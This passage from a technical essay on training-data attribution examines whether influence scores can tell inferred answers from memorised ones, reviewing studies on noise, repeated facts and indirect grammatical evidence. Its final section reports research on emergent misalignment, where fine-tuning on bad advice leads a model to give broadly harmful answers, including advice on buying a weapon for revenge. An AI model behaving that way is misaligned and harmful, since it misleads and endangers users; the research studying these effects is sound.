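Each document can have less influence on a reasoning answer than on a factual one, even when credit for the reasoning answer is concentrated in fewer documents. Suppose ten documents each score 0.10 for a factual answer, while for a reasoning answer one of them scores 0.05 and the other nine score 0.01 each. The top document's share of the credit is 36 per cent for the reasoning answer, compared with 10 per cent for the factual answer, and the effective number of sources is 7.9 instead of 10.

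For the 35B model, Ruis and colleagues plotted influence against rank for the top 500 documents on logarithmic axes. The line fell more steeply for reasoning questions than for factual ones, so credit was slightly more concentrated for reasoning. We would expect the opposite if reasoning drew a little from each of many documents. The table shows the average slopes, where a more negative number means more concentrated credit.

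| Model and questions | Reasoning | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, answered correctly | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| 7B, answered incorrectly | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| 35B, answered correctly | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| 35B, answered incorrectly | −0.38 | −0.34 |

(These slopes relate score to rank, so they are not the same as the exponent α that Grosse and colleagues fitted. A slope of −0.36 corresponds to an α of about 3.8.)

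The difference is small. The ten highest-scoring documents hold about 7.3 per cent of the top 500's influence for a reasoning question (slope −0.36) and 6.3 per cent for a factual one (slope −0.32). Only the comparison for the 35B model's correct answers was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The results are therefore better evidence against reasoning answers drawing on many more documents than for their drawing on fewer.

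Ruis and colleagues suggest that models may need to be trained on a fact many times before they memorise it, which would spread the credit for a factual answer over many documents, as with the ten web pages about Ana's friend. Their search gives this some support, since it often found the same answer more than once. For a question about the world's tallest mountain, four of the seven most influential documents contained the answer.

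They also warn that the steeper slopes could be noise. The steepest was for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92), where the document rated most influential was a page about a lunar eclipse over the Phoenix Islands in 1946. In large models, unrelated documents with large gradients sometimes get high scores, and nobody knows whether these documents influence the answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence estimates performed poorly in most of their tests.

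Ruis and colleagues doubt that noise explains the difference, because it should affect factual and reasoning questions equally. But the same noise could have a larger effect on reasoning questions, which have lower scores. An unrelated document that scores 0.05 on every question would rank below relevant documents that score 0.10 but above those that score 0.01. A few such documents would therefore steepen the slopes more for reasoning questions. The researchers also noticed irrelevant documents more often for the 35B model, where the difference was clearest.

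### From the scores to the mechanism

The control questions were meant to show whether the results depended on superficial features. For each model, ten resembled factual questions but gave the answer in the prompt. One described a fictional Goat Nebula in the constellation Minotaur and asked what the nebula was called. Another ten resembled reasoning questions but required no reasoning. One of these stated that there were 21 children on a bus and asked how many there were.

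Influence was higher on average and more variable for the control answers than for the reasoning answers. This suggests that a question doesn't get low, steady scores just because it looks like a maths problem. But a high score doesn't show that an answer was memorised, because the model could read "Goat Nebula" in its prompt and that answer's scores still resembled those of answers recalled from the weights. Many of the control answers were short, so answer length may have contributed here too.

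A more serious objection is that the models might have memorised the solutions from documents so rare that none of them were among the 5 million sampled. Low scores for reasoning would then mean only that the sample had missed those documents. If the full pretraining set held a trillion tokens, the sample would cover 0.25 per cent of it, and a document that occurred only once would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included. A fact would have to appear in about 280 documents for the sample to have an even chance of containing at least one of them.

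Ruis and colleagues raise this objection themselves but consider it unlikely for three reasons. One is that the influential documents are clearly relevant to the questions, while documents containing the answers to individual steps are in the sample but aren't influential. This is a good reply for arithmetic, but for slopes and linear equations they found few steps whose answers appear in the sample.

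They also point to the strong correlations between questions of the same type. These correlations show that some documents in the sample have a general influence, but documents outside the sample could have an even stronger influence.

The researchers' remaining reason is that the control questions gave different results. That makes it harder to blame the format of the questions, but the control answers were in the prompt, so the models didn't need rare documents to produce them. The researchers add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. This is perhaps their most convincing point, although it applies less well to slopes with two-digit coordinates. They describe their results as evidence rather than proof, and accept that models can still retrieve solutions that occur often enough in the training data.

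### What written solutions leave out

The scores cover the whole written solution, not just the final number. In a typical slope answer, the model states the formula, substitutes the coordinates and simplifies the result line by line. The particular numbers seemed to have little effect on the correlations between questions. The results therefore mainly show where the models learned to write out a method, and reveal much less about how they calculate each step.

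These results are even weaker evidence about latent reasoning, because a model that has written "7 − 4 = 3" can read the 3 from its own text and has only one multiplication left to do. The influence estimates also leave out the parameters of the attention layers, which may contribute to some kinds of reasoning.

The type of inference also differs. To answer a slope question, the model applies a general rule, which it may have seen in thousands of documents, to numbers given in the question. To answer the question about Ana, it needs two particular facts, each of which could come from a single document. The study doesn't show whether such an answer would have two high scores, thousands of low ones, or both.

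### Shared influence as a possible score

The correlations between questions suggest another way to look for inference. An auditor could check whether the documents that influence one answer also influence answers to other questions that require the same method. High correlations would suggest that the model learned something general. This measure avoids one problem with entropy and top-k shares, which measure how widely the credit for a single answer is spread. Ten copies of a statement about Ana's friend would spread the credit more widely, but they would not influence unrelated questions.

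This correlation is sensitive to formatting, though. Two slope questions with the same answer had a correlation of only 0.55 when one solution had fewer line breaks. Two control questions, about children on a bus and marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38 even though they involved no reasoning. Memorised answers can also share sources. The top document for the question about the tallest mountain was among the ten most influential for four other factual questions, and it contained the answer to one of them.

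The measure would probably also miss answers inferred from particular facts. "Where was Ana's closest friend born?" and "Where was Carl's closest friend born?" require the same kind of inference but different premises, so their most influential documents could be entirely different. We would therefore expect a low correlation for both memorised answers and answers inferred in this way.

It might help to compare the documents that influence the answer to a combined question with those that influence the answers to questions about its premises. If the model inferred "Lima", documents about Bo's birthplace should influence its answers to both "Where was Ana's closest friend born?" and "Where was Bo born?". If it memorised the conclusion, its answer to the combined question should depend more on documents that state the conclusion. But both answers contain the word "Lima", so the experimenter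 would also need a control question with the same answer and unrelated premises.

### Later studies

As of December 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the comparison on another family of large models, but several studies have tested parts of it in other ways.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) compares a model's output probabilities with how often related phrases from the question and answer occur together in the pretraining data. The correlation was strongest for factual questions, and it grew with model size only for those. Larger models produced more novel outputs in translation and reasoning. These results agree with the contrast Ruis and colleagues found between recall and reasoning, and they don't depend on influence functions. However, the method doesn't measure how many documents contribute to an answer.

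*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, a 2025 study, applies influence functions to the worked solutions that developers use to train a model after pretraining. It found that difficult maths examples helped with both maths and code. But Ruis and colleagues found no sign that documents about one type of reasoning helped with another. The results are compatible because the studies examined different stages of training and different tasks.

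Other work tests whether procedures help reasoning without using attribution. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), models received either facts, such as definitions and theorems, or procedures, such as solution plans, in their prompts. Both helped, but procedures generally helped more. For training, however, *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) finds that when a fixed budget is divided between individual facts and examples of multi-step reasoning, longer reasoning chains can require a larger share of facts.

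The closest extension uses much smaller models but checks its scores by retraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models of 86 and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of the 200 test problems in the missing order. The larger model trained with it eventually solved all 200, so it must have applied operations in an order absent from its training examples. It wrote out its steps, so this wasn't latent reasoning either.

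Lee and colleagues used *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, to trace the effect of each 512-token block of text through short stretches of training. When they changed the random seed or the training settings, the ranking of the blocks changed almost completely, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Ruis and colleagues had found a similarly low average correlation, 0.02, between the document scores of the 7B and 35B models for the same questions. They linked this to larger models' tendency to draw on more abstractly related text, but the newer result suggests that two models can differ this much even at the same size. A list of the top documents may therefore describe one training run rather than how models generally learn the task.

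Patterns across types of text were more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, were more than twice as common among the most helpful blocks as in the data overall. They were equally overrepresented among the most harmful blocks. StackExchange was also overrepresented at both ends of the rankings for Command R. To measure the net benefit of each type of text, Lee and colleagues resumed training from the point where the 152-million-parameter model was just starting to solve the test problems, leaving out one type at a time. They compared the results with those from removing the same number of random blocks.

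| Text removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code that carries out the steps | 139 |
| Descriptions of the steps in words | 144 |

The model couldn't learn the task without worked examples, which fits the idea that it learns a procedure from demonstrations. But the worked examples were also the only text in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to lay out an answer. Removing code from the arithmetic training made little difference, but code mattered more in the training before it. After the same amount of arithmetic training, an 86-million-parameter model first trained on code solved 130 of the test problems, compared with 26 for one first trained on web text.

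## What else can make an attribution profile diffuse?

An answer's profile can be diffuse even when the model simply recalled the answer. If the training data repeats a fact many times, many documents do contribute to the answer. In other cases only a few documents contribute, but the attribution method spreads its scores because it also responds to irrelevant text, familiar wording or random noise. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to know in advance which documents the model learned each fact from, and then change one property of the training data at a time.

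### Repeated statements

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts. In one task, each fact is about a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. The training documents present each fact in seven styles, including a tutorial, a test file and a cheat sheet, and the test questions use inputs and wording that appear in none of them. The names of the functions and values are new to the model's vocabulary, so it can't have learned the facts anywhere else.

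The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02 in every condition. Recall for TRAK, which compares randomly compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. Recall for EK-FAC, the form of influence function that Grosse and colleagues and Ruis and colleagues used, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Attribution got worse even as the model learned the facts better, with its accuracy rising from 89 to 100 per cent.

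Recall measures ranking, not spread, but a method that ranks unrelated documents alongside the right ones has also scattered credit over them.

Some of the fall in recall may come from training on each document fewer times, not from stating each fact in more documents. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps (twice that with the distractors described below), which meant 200 passes over the data with one document per fact but only 4 with fifty. The model therefore trained on each fact about 200 times in both conditions.

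### Irrelevant and confident tokens

A document's gradient is an average over all its tokens, although often only a few of them state the fact. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, about the average in the benchmark, and three of them state the fact and score 1 each, while the other 237 get random scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sum of the random scores has a standard deviation of about 3.1, about as large as the total score of the three tokens that state the fact, so a document about something else can easily outrank the right one.

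The usual loss also weakens the signal. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln[p/(1−p)]. The slope of the first with respect to p is −1/p, and the slope of the second is −1/[p(1−p)]. The first is therefore (1−p) times the second, and by the chain rule the same holds for the gradients with respect to the parameters:

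$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The factor is 0.01 for an answer token with p = 0.99 and 0.8 for an unusual word with p = 0.2. Cross-entropy therefore gives the answer token eighty times less weight, relative to the unusual word, than log-odds would. This weighting is reasonable for estimating what the model would learn from one more training step, because it has little left to learn about a token it already predicts, but it is misleading for finding where the model learned that token.

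Repetition may make the problem worse. After training on fifty differently worded documents that state the same value, a model may predict that value almost perfectly but still predict the surrounding prose poorly. Most of each document's gradient would then come from the prose. This explanation would fit the fall in recall, but Yu and colleagues did not test it separately.

They tested two remedies: computing gradients from the log-odds, and averaging only a document's ten highest token scores. The table gives the recall of Grad-Dot, which multiplies the raw gradients without a Hessian. The test used 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus an equal number of distracting documents.

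| Loss | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

All four cases used the same model and training data. The standard score barely distinguished the documents about a fact from the rest, while with both changes the two groups separated completely. A flat profile can therefore come from the estimator rather than the answer. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

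Changing the loss to log-odds also helped on FTRACE-TREX, an older fact-tracing benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method found documents the model needed. The fall grew from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK with log-odds, and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC with both changes. But keeping only the top tokens made at most six points' difference on this benchmark, so irrelevant tokens seem to matter less in some datasets than in others.

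The confidence factor may also matter less in ordinary pretraining, where a model is trained on each text only once or twice. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied TRAK to an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. TRAK multiplies each text's score by its average value of 1−p. In their tests, this average ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and had little effect on the results. However, an average over a whole text can hide a few very confident tokens.

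### Similar wording

The distracting documents in the benchmark are single lines with exactly the same format as the test questions. Each names a different function but ends in the same value as the fact it accompanies. Adding these documents reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero, however many documents there were per fact, and also lowered EK-FAC's recall.

The benchmark counts crediting these lines as an error because they don't mention the function in the question. But a model trained on them may learn to end sentences of this form with that value, which would make the right answer more probable. A method that credits them could then correctly identify what influenced the answer and still fail to find the source of the fact.

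Another task in the benchmark is closer to inference. Its training documents state rules, for example that luggage with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and all other luggage goes to the Cedar queue. The test prompt describes a "valise", a word that doesn't appear in those documents, with a new combination of properties. The model must apply the rule to this description, so its answer counts as inferred, even though a single document contains the whole rule.

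No gradient-based method in its standard form recovered more than 32 per cent of the relevant documents on this task. Most of the methods did about as badly on the plain function values, so such scattered credit is not a reliable sign of rule-following. In one example, cross-entropy ranked a document that stated the right rule 1,499th out of 1,500 and gave high scores to the names of items. Log-odds ranked the same document 12th and gave high scores to the words "Cedar" and "Birch".

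### Names, relations and educated guesses

Chang and colleagues compared BM25, a standard keyword search, with TrackStar, their own gradient-based method, for finding the texts behind 5,415 facts among the 365 million passages on which they had trained their model. They scored each method by averaging, across the facts, 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer.

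| Method | Average of 1 ÷ rank | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.90 per cent for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

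The extra training step favours TrackStar because both depend on the finished model's gradients. The step also measures what the model can still learn, which may be very little for a fact it already knows well. The results therefore don't show that passages stating the fact were unimportant when the model first learned it.

Many of the influential passages supported the answer only in a general way. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a political scientist, Alemayehu Mariam. When it named the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a note on a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Such passages may teach the model which names go with which countries, or which kinds of answer suit a question. The top passages stated the fact more often when it had 100 to 1,000 matching passages in the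 training data. For those facts, close to 40 per cent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 per cent at least partly matched the name of one of the entities.

A model that guesses a city from a first name is taking a shortcut, but its attribution profile could still include thousands of texts about people with similar names. Real inference can produce a similar profile. When a model was asked about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage in the profile stated that the poet was born in Amsterdam. The model may have combined this with the fact that people in Amsterdam speak Dutch, or it may have guessed from the surname.

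Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check whether influential sentences contain what the model needs. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that had a particular property. Some properties were grammatical patterns, such as the choice of "himself" in "The boy hurt himself", and others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact a model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one entity, unless that entity appeared at least 30,000 times.

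With the largest training sets, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy to chance or below for three of the four grammatical patterns. Facts were much harder to remove. In the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts with at least ten matching sentences fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Of the roughly 660 facts that the original model got right, the retrained model got 261 wrong and about 400 right. It also got some new facts right, partly because common wrong answers had disappeared from the data. The filter can miss unusual names for an entity, so some statements of the removed facts may have stayed in the data.

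The researchers then examined the ten most influential sentences for each of the 261 lost facts, which seemed to depend on the removed text. Only 19 per cent of these sentences mentioned both entities, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. An overlapping 22 per cent had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the influence of these fragments to a common adjustment that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short sentence. A few sentences contained the relation, such as "capital of", but the wrong entity or none.

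Not all of this is error, because the filter had also removed many of the sentences that mentioned one entity. But the model almost certainly learned these facts from text, and most of the top credit still went to sentences that didn't connect the two entities.

The same test is much harder to apply to inferred answers. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that when a model acquires a property by composition, no filtered set of examples fully isolates it. An experimenter could remove a premise instead, but would first have to know that the model uses it.

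Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, obtained a similar result by changing short stretches of pretraining for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and intermediate versions. They selected facts that a model had first learned by the end of a stretch, replaced the documents that mentioned both entities, and repeated the training. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always choosing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either entity, the models no longer learned the facts. This required replacing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents, compared with at most 5 per cent for those that mentioned both.

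The experiment left earlier training data unchanged, so the models may have learned the facts from documents there that mention both entities. The researchers also suggest that chains of documents could connect the two entities. The models could therefore have inferred some of the surviving answers, but the experiment can't identify which.

Counting statements leads to the same uncertainty. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on Wikipedia and related their accuracy on multiple-choice questions to x, the number of sentences that mention both entities. Their fitted curve has the form

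$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where α is larger for models that learn from fewer examples. At x = 0 the curve gives an accuracy of 12 per cent for every model. The questions have about 32 possible answers on average, so random guessing would score only a few per cent. Christoph and colleagues suggest that their simple matching missed some statements, that the models learned from related facts, or that they made educated guesses. The absence of a matching sentence is therefore not enough to label an answer as inferred.

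### Noise in the scores

Over a large training set, tiny random errors in the scores can add up to far more than a real effect. Suppose one document is responsible for an answer and scores 1, while a million others have no effect but get random scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. About half a million of these scores will be positive, averaging 0.008 and adding up to about 4,000. The responsible document still ranks first by a wide margin, but it holds only 0.025 per cent of the positive influence. The credit would therefore look almost perfectly spread, whether measured by entropy or by the share held by the top few documents.

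Training itself is one source of noise, because the same data can produce different models if the starting parameters or the order of the examples change. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing the order of two examples. One of the two had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated training with the same data in the same order. They attribute this to how the work is divided among processors.

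How much this matters depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied a common test of attribution methods, in which researchers retrain a model on random subsets of the data and correlate its outputs with the method's predictions. Let λ be the variance between training runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. If the researchers average R runs per subset, noise multiplies the correlation by

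$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia articles, λ was 0.39, so a perfect method would get a correlation of 0.85 with one run per subset and 0.96 with five. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, and the correlations would be 0.48 and 0.77. These numbers are for removing many examples at once. Removing a single document usually has a much smaller effect, which noise can more easily hide.

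Averaging scores over independent runs reduces random errors. In the example with a million documents, 100 runs would cut the noise to a tenth but raise the responsible document's share to only 0.25 per cent. An average can also hide real differences. Panda and colleagues compare two examples with the same average effect. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. They propose measuring influence by how easily a statistical test can tell runs with an example from runs without it. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) likewise aim to predict how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data.

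Other errors are systematic, so averaging doesn't remove them. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied methods that follow an example's effect through the rest of training. These methods usually assume a simpler training algorithm than AdamW, which most developers use. Correcting this mismatch for GPT-2 raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate tested. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate, but from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Similar answers from two models could therefore get very different profiles because the models were trained at different learning rates.

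### How much evidence is a diffuse profile?

With so many other possible causes, a diffuse profile may be only weak evidence of inference. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 80 per cent of inferred answers and 60 per cent of recalled answers have diffuse profiles. An auditor examines 100 answers of each kind without knowing which is which. Of the 140 with diffuse profiles, 80 are inferred, so a diffuse profile raises the probability of inference from 50 to only 57 per cent. In general,

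$$\frac{P(\text{inferred}\mid\text{diffuse})}{P(\text{recalled}\mid\text{diffuse})} = \frac{P(\text{diffuse}\mid\text{inferred})}{P(\text{diffuse}\mid\text{recalled})}\times\frac{P(\text{inferred})}{P(\text{recalled})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, here 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. If only 10 per cent of the answers were inferred, an answer with a diffuse profile would have a 13 per cent probability of having been inferred.

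Using several attribution methods may not help much, because their results would not be independent. A fact that appears in fifty documents would tend to produce a diffuse profile under all of them. Five independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would together raise a probability of 50 per cent to 81 per cent, but five tests that tend to agree for this reason would raise it less.

It would be more useful to make diffuse profiles rarer among recalled answers, with a separate control for each cause.

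| Cause | Control |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | Group documents by the fact they state, and score or remove each group as a whole |
| Irrelevant tokens | Score each token and keep only the highest-scoring ones |
| Confident tokens | Compute gradients from log-odds |
| Similar wording | Subtract the influence on a question with the same wording but different facts |
| Names and other general associations | Compare with a question about an invented person with a similar name |
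| Random noise | Average over several training runs, and ignore scores no larger than those of documents that can't matter |

Some of these controls need care. Sindlinger and colleagues tried a version of the control for wording, subtracting a sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. The subtraction was essential for two of their grammatical patterns but changed the rankings for facts only slightly. Yu and colleagues point out that real data has no ground truth for choosing how many tokens to keep.

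If the controls reduced the share of recalled answers with diffuse profiles from 60 to 20 per cent and left the share for inferred answers at 80 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be 4, and a diffuse profile would raise the probability of inference from 50 to 80 per cent. But the controls would probably affect inferred answers too. Once an experimenter groups documents by fact, an answer inferred from two premises has only two sources, which most people wouldn't call diffuse. If the rate for inferred answers fell to 30 per cent, the ratio would be only 1.5. The experimenter would therefore have to measure both rates on answers of known origin, using the same model and attribution method. Counting the groups that an answer needs might work better than measuring how widely the credit is spread.

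## What does attribution find when a model infers a pattern that no training document states?

Grouping documents by the fact they state works when an answer depends on two or three facts. But a model can also learn a pattern from thousands of documents that each contain a little evidence of it, and then nobody can write a short list of premises.

In the best-known example, *Connecting the Dots*, researchers gave codenames to Paris, Tokyo and three other cities, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,045 statements about each. Paris was "City 50337", and a typical statement gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The statements named only cities at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. When asked which city a codename stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average, without written reasoning.

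The distance to Sydney places City 50337 on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually rules one out. With exact distances, a geographer could therefore locate the city from almost any three statements, and 5,045 statements contain about 21 billion sets of three. The model needs many more than three statements, but it can do without any particular one. In contrast, the question about Ana's friend cannot be answered without the premise about Bo's birthplace.

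In a case closer to Ana's, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025, *Out-of-Context Abduction*) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always replies in German. After seeing German replies in its own conversation, the model could give its name as Pangolin, while a model without that training could not. The many descriptions all supplied the same missing fact, so filtering out every one would remove this ability, whereas a developer can't remove a model's ability to identify City 50337 by filtering out one fact.

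### Credit for a pattern

Suppose that twenty documents each reveal part of a pattern, and the model gives the right answer if it trains on any five of them. Every leave-one-out effect is then 0 and every Shapley value is 1/20. The scores would be the same if ten of the documents stated one premise and ten stated the other, or if all twenty stated the conclusion.

The interaction between two documents now depends on how many others are present. With exactly three others, the model needs both documents to reach five, so the interaction is +1. With exactly four others, either document is enough, so the interaction is −1. With any other number, it is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives each possible number of other documents a total weight of 1/19, so the two cases cancel and the index is 0.

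| Twenty documents | Two premises, ten copies each | Conclusion stated twenty times | Pattern that needs any five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each document | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Shapley interaction index of a pair | +1/19 or −0.058 | −1/19 | 0 |
| Fewest removals that destroy the answer | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Chance that two documents picked at random are enough | 53% | 100% | 0% |

Training on very small samples therefore separates the cases better than the individual scores do.

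Real evidence usually accumulates gradually, with no sharp threshold. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, models trained on single coin flips had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. An ideal statistician would raise the log-odds that the coin is the 80 per cent one by ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, for each head and lower them by ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for each tail. *Connecting the Dots* calculates that 90 per cent confidence requires at least 122 flips. With 98 heads and 24 tails, the heads raise the log-odds by 13.1 and the tails lower them by 9.7, for a net increase of 3.4.

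The correct profile here has 98 small positive scores and 24 larger negative ones. Even a perfect attribution method would produce a diffuse profile, because the evidence is spread out. A summary that left out the negative scores would not show that the tails cancel about three quarters of the heads' effect.

### Grammar without direct examples

Language models can learn grammatical constructions that are rare or absent in their training data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the training sentences that make this possible. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 constructions, using pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. In one construction, a relative clause separates a reflexive pronoun from the noun it refers to, as in "A lot of actresses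 that thought about Alice healed themselves", where "herself" would be wrong.

For each construction, the researchers scored every training sentence, excluded those that showed the construction directly, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the data. For the reflexive construction, these sentences included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the right kind of agreement but no relative clause.

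They then retrained the models without these sentences. For all 15 constructions in all five models, this lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one construction typically lowered accuracy on the others by only 0.3 points, so the method had not just found generally useful sentences.

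The table gives the share of the most influential sentences that showed the construction directly and the accuracy after each kind of removal. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Construction | Direct, top 100 | Direct, top 60,000 | Accuracy, random sentences removed | Accuracy, indirect evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights darkening" | 90% | 15% | 97% | 92% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 71% | 34% | 90% | 80% |
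| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 11% | 1% | 84% | 42% |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | 1% | 0.1% | 62% | 34% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 51% | 6% |

In the first row, the conclusion depends on the cut-off. The top 100 sentences alone suggest that the models learned this construction from direct examples, but 85 per cent of the top 60,000 are indirect.

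For two constructions, Dai and colleagues also removed only the top 20,000 indirect sentences, which caused about 60 per cent of the loss from removing all 60,000. The influence is therefore concentrated towards the top of the ranking but still extends over tens of thousands of sentences.

Some of this evidence is less indirect than the name suggests. For agreement between words like "this" and "sketch", the filter removed only sentences containing nouns used in the test, so it left phrases like "those products", which show the same rule with another noun. The reflexive example is better evidence that the models learn from related constructions.

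Scores far below 50 per cent are also hard to interpret. A model that gets 6 per cent right consistently prefers the ungrammatical sentence, rather than guessing between the two. Dai and colleagues warn that, for constructions the models had learned poorly, the removal may only have shifted preferences tied to the test sentences' templates.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

When developers fine-tune a model on bad advice about one subject, it may also give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. None of the training examples contains an instruction to behave badly on other subjects, so the model has generalised from them.

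In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which examples cause this. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and ran separate experiments with advice about cars and education. They then gave the model 44 general questions and had another model judge the answers. Fewer than 5 per cent of the original model's answers were misaligned. To test the influence scores, they removed a fifth of the career examples and retrained the model.

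| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | about 45% |
| Random fifth removed | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth removed | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth removed | almost 55% |

The scores clearly have some predictive value, but no small group of examples is necessary for the misbehavior. Without the 1,180 most influential examples, the model still misbehaves almost as often.

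A small group of examples can be enough to produce misalignment, though. Training on a random 5 per cent (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. Selecting the 5 per cent by influence gave misalignment rates from about 20 to 60 per cent. When Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence and trained on each tenth separately, the misalignment rate generally rose with the influence scores across the whole range. They conclude that influence varies gradually, with no sharp division between a few highly influential examples and the rest.

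Training on 1 per cent of the examples, or 59, had little effect, but this may have been because training was too short rather than because the model needs more examples. With 16 examples per training step, 59 examples allow only four steps, and the learning rate normally takes ten steps to reach its maximum. When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1 per cent produced most of the full effect, while the least influential 1 per cent had hardly any.

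An example's effect also depends on the other examples in the training set. The least influential examples cause some misalignment when the model trains on them alone, yet removing them from the full set makes the model more misaligned. Repeating the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference, which counts against the possible explanation that the least influential examples take up steps that more harmful ones would otherwise use.

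Harmless examples can dilute the effect too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. Broad misalignment appeared only when the share of incorrect answers reached a threshold, which ranged from 25 to 75 per cent depending on the subject. The lowest threshold is 1,500 answers, far more than the 295 that were enough for Paulo and colleagues. The models and data differ, but the proportion of bad examples seems to matter as well as their number.

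In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, which is that an ordinary influence score measures a document's effect on one particular answer, including the answer's incidental wording. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on slanted opinions and asked it a question about revenge. It responded with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions then gave high scores to groups of documents about legal terms and tax relief.

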